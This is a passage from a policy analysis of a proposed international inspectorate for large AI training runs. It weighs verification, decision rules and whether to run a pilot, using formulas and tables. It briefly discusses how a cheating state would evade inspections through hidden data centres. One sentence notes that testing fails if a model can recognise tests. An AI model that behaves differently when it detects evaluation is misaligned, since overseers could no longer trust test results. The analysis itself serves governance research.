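Small trials may also fail to predict how countries will behave when the stakes are high. A country that volunteers a data centre for a practice inspection has nothing to hide there and loses nothing if the inspectors find a planted violation. A country close to a decisive lead in AI would have more to hide and more reason to cheat. Organisers could raise the stakes gradually, for instance by moving from public models to unreleased ones, but no trial can reproduce a real crisis. A failed trial is more informative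 than a successful one, because inspectors who miss violations in a cooperative country will probably miss more in a hostile one.

AI may also advance faster than the stages can be completed. The Network took 20 months to publish its first testing guide. If agreeing on safeguards and starting to monitor them each took as long, Belfield's trial inspections would begin in late 2029. With a new generation of models every six months, six or seven generations would come out before then. Running trial inspections now, alongside the negotiations, would avoid this delay, since they don't depend on a finished set of safeguards.

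Governments could also agree in advance on powers that would take effect only after a specified event. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a participant complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed its validity. An AI treaty could similarly make inspections compulsory after a specified kind of accident. It would be difficult to choose a trigger clear enough to prevent arguments but broad enough to cover the next accident.

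### Baselines, reviews and expiry dates

A new body's effect is much easier to judge if someone measures the situation before it starts. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the spread of cyber capabilities this way. It found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An agency meant to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities should be judged against this trend, not just the latest figure. It might be a success if the gap merely stayed at four to seven months after the agency opened.

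Bodies that share benefits need baselines too. A UN envoy cited by Mills says that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 of the chips used for AI. WAICO could publish the same count each year. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) could provide a wider starting point, although a few measurements repeated in the same way are more useful for this purpose than a summary of research.

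A scheduled review makes governments look at the results. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue at its session beginning in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. This is a weak commitment because the Assembly is not required to decide. The Montreal Protocol's is stronger, since members must reassess their controls at least every four years using current scientific and economic evidence. They can also tighten cuts to chemicals already listed without every country ratifying a new treaty. An AI review would need similar authority to change thresholds and would have to happen more often.

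An expiry date puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep an institution. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave countries without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for stronger reviews and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. That zone still does not exist, and the nuclear powers no longer need anyone's vote to keep the treaty in force. An AI body could avoid this loss of leverage by requiring a new vote every few years, but that would also give a dissatisfied power regular chances to shut down an agency that was working.

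## Combining the evidence into an estimate and a decision

Reviews and expiry dates make a bad decision easier to reverse, but governments still have to decide whether to found a body. Suppose they are considering an inspectorate for the largest AI training runs, much like Belfield's agency but with no role in sharing benefits. Members would stop selling advanced chips to a country that cheated. A rough estimate of the inspectorate's effect over ten years needs eight uncertain inputs, several of which are little better than guesses.

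### The formula and its inputs

Net effect = *j* × (*d* × *b* × *f* × *r* × *V* − *S* − *m* × *L*) − *C*

The inspectorate prevents harm only if the key states join (*j*), inspectors detect serious violations (*d*) and detection changes what the violators do (*b*). If all three happen, the harm avoided is *f* × *r* × *V*, where *r* is the risk of catastrophe without the inspectorate, *f* is the share of that risk that full compliance would remove, and *V* is the value of the lives at stake. The benefits lost to slower AI development (*S*) count against this, as does the chance of misuse or lock-in (*m*) times the harm it would cause (*L*). Both are inside the brackets because an inspectorate that the United States and China ignored would slow AI development very little and learn few secrets, though it would still have to pay its staff (*C*).

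To compare lives with money, we measure both in years of world output, each worth roughly $120 trillion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, adjusts this for a catastrophe ten years away and gets about 120 times a year's output per person. If the same multiple applies worldwide, *V* is 120 years of output, and removing one percentage point of risk is worth 1.2 years of output. This estimate counts only people alive today and only a catastrophe that kills everyone. It also puts a higher dollar value on lives in rich countries, which many people would reject.

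The ranges below are illustrative. The low column has the values least favourable to the inspectorate, so it shows the highest costs. *S*, *L* and *C* are percentages of one year's world output.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *j*: key states join | 5% | 20% | 50% | Theory, current politics |
| *d*: inspectors detect a serious violation | 20% | 50% | 80% | Nuclear cases, engineering studies |
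| *b*: detection changes behaviour | 10% | 30% | 50% | Statistics on many organisations |
| *r*: catastrophe within ten years | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Expert forecasts |
| *f*: share of the risk that compliance removes | 5% | 20% | 50% | Mostly guesswork |
| *S*: benefits lost to slower development | 20% | 1% | 0.04% | Mostly guesswork |
| *m* × *L*: misuse or lock-in | 5% × 400% | 2% × 50% | 0.5% × 10% | Theory, past abuses |
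| *C*: running costs | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.002% | Budgets of real bodies |
| **Net effect** | **−2.1%** | **+0.3%** | **+60%** | |

In dollars, the results are a loss of $2.5 trillion, a gain of about $370 billion and a gain of $72 trillion. The middle result comes from lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.006 percentage points, or about one in 17,000.

### Where the ranges come from

Theory gives some hope that rivals would join. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence once the expected harm from losing control exceeds the gain from winning the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar argument with numbers. If keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, losing is worth nothing, and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe,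 then breaking the agreement benefits a state only if its chance of winning is above 1 ÷ (0.9 × 1.5), or 74%. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. An American official might well believe that the United States has chances this high, and the country currently rejects international control, so 20% for *j* may be too high.

The chance of detecting a violation depends on the weakest part of the inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models came from the declared training, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres are not doing anything undeclared, and that nobody has hidden data centres. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in each of the first three areas but only 30% of hidden data centres, a cheat who knows these figures will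 build a hidden data centre and face a 30% chance of being caught, rather than the 75% average across the four areas.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, power meters and whistleblowers. States could start whistleblower programmes and staff interviews fairly soon. It will probably be possible to evade the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them, so the range for *d* is wide.

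The range for *b* is the earlier base rate for new organisations, from 10% for those without penalties to 50% for those with them. There is little AI-specific evidence to use instead, as Wallsten found few studies of whether summits, codes of conduct or safety institutes change developers' choices.

Jones's baseline for *r* is 1% over the next decade or so. Jones also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The share of this risk that compliance would remove is harder to estimate because the rules might be the wrong ones. For example, inspectors could verify that every model stayed below a computing limit, but the limit might do nothing for safety.

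The low value for *S* assumes a one-year delay when AI would otherwise be adding 20% to world output. The middle value assumes a two-month delay when AI would be adding 6%. The worst case for *L* is a loss worth four years of output, for instance because one country used the inspectorate to make its dominance permanent. Running costs are easier to estimate. The high column uses the cost of IAEA safeguards, about €160 million a year. In the low column, states also have to replace four million AI chips that lack adequate security features, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 per chip.

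### Which inputs change the sign

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input | Net effect at its low value | Net effect at its high value | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| *j* | +0.07% | +0.79% | 0.6% |
| *d* | −0.12% | +0.74% | 28% |
| *b* | −0.17% | +0.79% | 17% |
| *r* | −0.34% | +3.19% | 0.57% |
| *f* | −0.23% | +1.39% | 11% |
| *S* | −3.49% | +0.50% | 2.55% |
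| *m* × *L* | −3.49% | +0.50% | 2.55% |
| *C* | +0.22% | +0.32% | 0.32% |

The running costs and the chance of joining are the only inputs that cannot change the sign of the estimate within their ranges. Complaints about an expensive bureaucracy therefore matter much less than the argument about slower development. Doubts about whether states will join are a reason to expect a small effect, but not a harmful one. If the inspectorate is harmful, wider membership increases the harm. With every other input at its low value, raising *j* from 5% to 50% increases the loss from 2.1% to 20%.

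This treats joining as all or nothing. If the leading country joined and its main rival stayed out, the inspectorate could do harm even with good inspectors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, some rules that lowered the leader's risk of catastrophe raised the world's risk, because they slowed the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up when AI was most dangerous.

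Informed people disagree about whether *r* is above or below 0.57% over ten years, the value at which the sign changes. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which implies a ten-year risk well below 0.57%. The median expert gave 3%, which implies a ten-year risk above 0.57% if at least a fifth of the total risk falls within those ten years. Both groups gave these figures in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI.

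Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss break-even analysis as one way to assess rules whose costs and benefits are too uncertain for a standard calculation. Here it means asking how often the inspectorate must succeed, in the sense of both detecting violations and changing behaviour, for the benefits to cover the costs:

break-even chance = (*S* + *m* × *L* + *C* ÷ *j*) ÷ (*f* × *r* × *V*)

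With the middle values, the inspectorate needs to succeed about 8.5% of the time (2.05 ÷ 24). The middle estimate of its chance of success is 15% (0.5 × 0.3), and the base rate for organisations with penalties is 20–50%. Both are above 8.5%, so the inspectorate passes. An inspectorate without penalties, with a base rate of 10–20%, passes only narrowly. With the high values, the inspectorate needs to succeed only 0.03% of the time, and with the low values, even certain success would not be enough.

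Jones ran a similar test of spending on AI safety in general, with 10 million simulations that drew each input at random from a range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to future generations. These are good arguments for spending money but weaker ones for an inspectorate, because the spending Jones models does not slow AI down or give anyone power over it. Those are the two most damaging effects in the table above.

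### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the steps are independent. Suppose governments are equally likely to be cooperative or hostile. If they are cooperative, *d* is 80% and *b* is 50%. If they are hostile, *d* is 20% and *b* is 10%. The averages are still 50% and 30%, which multiply to 15%, but the chance of success is 40% in the first case and 2% in the second, so the true overall chance is 21%. Making one step more likely can also make another less likely. For example, Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that more intrusive inspections would raise *d* but lower *j*.

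Correlation between the inputs can change the sign of the estimate. If each input is equally likely to take its low, middle or high value, independently of the others, the average net effect is −1.3%, although the middle result is +0.3%. The average is lower because the worst values of *S* and *m* × *L* are much larger than the middle ones. If the inputs always move together, the average is +19%. Nobody knows whether the inputs are closer to being independent or to always moving together.

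Backup checks add little if one trick can defeat them all, just as repeatedly testing a model adds little if the model can recognise the tests.

The choice of steps also affects the estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the key states join might split this into signing, ratifying and paying, give each 60%, and end up with 22%. Multiplying the base rate by *d* also counts some failures twice, because the base rate comes from whole organisations, some of which failed because they detected nothing. Comparing the break-even chance with the base rate avoids this double counting and is probably the more trustworthy of the two calculations.

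A chain also leaves out other ways the institution could raise or lower the risk. For example, the inspectorate's records might help member governments agree on a pause that halves the risk, even without any detected violation. A 2% chance of this would by itself raise the middle result from 0.3% to 0.55%. Including the chance that inspections give false reassurance would lower it. Someone checking an estimate like this one should spend more time looking for missing routes than refining the second decimal place of *d*.

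### Favourable cases and a low base rate

Case histories, statistics and theory all indicate that an inspectorate needs penalties to back its findings. Inspectors found North Korea in violation, but the Security Council did not act on the finding and the weapons program continued. Hoffman's team reviewed treaties and found that, outside trade and finance, only those with enforcement had better results. Theorists also expect deep agreements to need larger penalties. The treaty review adds the most support because it covers many subjects. Much of the other evidence, including Fuhrmann and Lupu's statistics, the histories of the IAEA and some of Coe and Vaynman's cases, comes from the nuclear weapons regime, so these three sources should not count as separate confirmations.

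The case histories and the base rate suggest different answers about how often new bodies work. The IAEA and ICAO both probably did some good, but the estimated success rate for organisations outside trade and finance is 11–27%. The base rate is the better starting point because the two agencies are famous survivors. The case histories are more useful for deciding how far to move from that rate.

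Suppose the starting estimate of success is 30%, or odds of three to seven. Frontier AI depends on chips that only a few companies make. If a concentrated industry like this is twice as common among successful regimes as among failed ones, the odds double to six to seven, or 46%. If very fast technical change is twice as common among the failures, the estimate drops back to 30%. Both factors of two are guesses, but writing them down gives other people much more to dispute than a claim like "the IAEA worked."

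Theory and current politics suggest different answers about whether states will join. For the next year or two, forecasts about specific votes or summits deserve more weight than theory. The early AI bodies are weak evidence about *b* in either direction, because none has tried to make an unwilling government change its behavior.

### Rules for choosing

Under deep uncertainty, informed people can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would supply them. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, the most common response is sensitivity analysis, as in the table of sign changes. This shows what the answer depends on, but not which option to choose.

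*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the standard approach. The decision-maker lists the options and the possible states of the world, then drops any option that another option matches or beats in every state. No rule for choosing among the rest is best in all circumstances.

Suppose governments can create the inspectorate now, run a two-year pilot before deciding, or wait five years. The estimate's inputs define three possible worlds. Every input has its high value in the useful world and its middle value in the middling world. In the harmful world, every input has its low value, except that the key states have a 50% chance of joining. The payoffs are changes relative to having no inspectorate, as a percentage of one year's world output.

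| Option | Harmful world | Middling world | Useful world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create now | −20 | +0.3 | +60 | 20 |
| Pilot | −2 | +0.2 | +48 | 12 |
| Wait | 0 | +0.1 | +24 | 36 |

We also assume that if the inspectorate would be useful, the delay from running a pilot loses a fifth of the benefit and waiting loses three fifths. If it would be harmful, we assume that a government that runs a pilot sees the problem and stops nine times out of ten, and that a government that waits never builds the inspectorate.

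**Expected value** is the average of an option's payoffs, weighted by probability. If the three worlds are equally likely, the pilot is worth 15.4, creating the inspectorate now 13.4, and waiting 8.0. People who disagree about the probabilities can use ranges instead. Creating the inspectorate now is best if the useful world is at least about one and a half times as likely as the harmful one. Waiting is best only if the harmful world is more than about 12 times as likely as the useful one. Between those ratios, the pilot is best.

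**Avoiding the worst case**, or maximin, means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In the table, that option is waiting. Maximin will almost always favour waiting when payoffs are measured as changes from having no inspectorate, because a government that builds nothing can't lose by that measure. Suppose the payoffs also include the danger from AI itself. In the useful world *r* is 5%, so the expected loss without an inspectorate is 600% of a year's output. Creating it now reduces this to 540%, the pilot to 552% and waiting to 576%. The useful world then becomes the worst case for all three options, and maximin favours creating the inspectorate now. Anyone who appeals to the worst case therefore needs to say whether it includes the catastrophe.

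**Minimising regret** avoids this problem. Regret is the gap between an option's outcome in a given world and the best option's outcome there, so adding the same background danger to all three options doesn't change it. The largest regret is 12 for the pilot, 20 for creating the inspectorate now and 36 for waiting, so this rule selects the pilot. Dominitz and Manski find the rule appealing because it measures how far a choice can fall short of the best one.

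They also warn that the choice can vary markedly with the list of possible states of the world. If the key states have only a 5% chance of joining in the harmful world, creating the inspectorate now loses 2.1 there instead of 20. That option's largest regret falls to 2.1 while the pilot's stays at 12, so the rule now selects immediate creation. Dominitz and Manski use "incredible certitude" for strong conclusions that rest on assumptions without credible support, and leaving out an inconvenient world can easily lead to such conclusions.

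**Robust decision-making** is a broader approach. Analysts test each option in many possible worlds and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) did this for climate policy. It built 100 models of the climate and economy from published components, used them to work out policies, tested how each policy would do if a different model were true, and ranked the policies by their largest regret. This ranking favoured faster emissions cuts, so robust decision-making doesn't always lead to caution about acting.

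For the inspectorate, it is useful to know when the pilot stops being the best choice. If the worlds are equally likely, creating the inspectorate now becomes better when the two-year delay loses more than 30% of the benefit instead of 20%, or when governments would stop a harmful inspectorate less than about 60% of the time.

### When a pilot is worth the delay

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the example with equally likely worlds, the pilot gains 6 points over creating the inspectorate now because governments can usually stop a harmful inspectorate, and it loses 4 points because a useful one starts late. After subtracting the loss from delay, the information is worth 2 points.

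Uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, test it or wait. More uncertainty makes both testing and waiting more attractive, and testing beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the test costs. Tewari is an investor writing about firms, but governments considering a new institution face a choice with the same structure. They would do better to wait than to run a pilot inspectorate that taught them nothing they could not learn by watching, because the pilot would cost more.

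Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a related result for AI products. In their model, when regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risks, the best policy is to choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then release or withdraw the product based on what the trial reveals. An inspectorate is harder to withdraw than a product. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined agreements including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none states specific conditions under which the whole treaty ends. Most only let individual states leave. Governments that want to be able to end a pilot after seeing its results would have to write down in advance which results would end it.

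*The Value of Waiting*, from the American think tank AEI, uses option value to argue against early regulation, because in a new market it is often better to see where problems arise than to rush. This argument is reasonable when the choice will still be open later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree that governments should avoid heavy rules for now, partly because regulatory regimes are hard to change once they exist. But they add that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so governments that start only when the danger is obvious will probably miss the period in which a proportionate response is possible. On this view, governments have to spend money and start work early to keep their options open.

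Waiting can also give the AI industry more influence over the decision, because officials learn about AI as it is used, and that use also makes the industry politically stronger. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, therefore suggests creating a dedicated agency early, though the industry could capture the agency.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses option value to argue for restraint. People who learn that a technology is too dangerous can stop developing it, but they can't undo what they have already developed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and argues for conservative limits now, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. *Technology Speed Limits* also gives a good reason for doubt. It judges that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature,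 because later systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a lot from building them. That judgement dates from June 2026, before the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach.

Gan's model shows how an opportunity to cooperate can disappear over time. Two countries have paused frontier development, but their computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumed would reach the frontier. The time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. With less warning, the countries need more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than one of them gains from cooperating. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement doesn't work at all.

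These months count from the start of a pause, so they are not a deadline for signing a treaty. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, and the model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring exposes. But it suggests that a pilot can do more than provide information, because trial inspections that halved the cost of monitoring could make a later pause last about a year longer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) similarly argues that safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger to come, and that delaying the research is worthwhile only if stronger models would make it much more productive and early results would go out of date.

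The most useful pilot would start soon and measure the inputs that can change the sign of the estimate. Trial inspections would provide a lot of information about *d*, which needs to be above 28% in the middle estimate. A trial with as few as 20 planted violations could be enough to show that it is. The inspections would also help estimate *m* by showing which secrets they expose. They would provide almost no information about *r*, and waiting for agreement on it would mean waiting indefinitely. Some of the preparation requires few resources. Forethought recommends working out a detailed design for an international project before there is political demand for one, in case an event suddenly creates that demand, and the same advice applies to an inspectorate.
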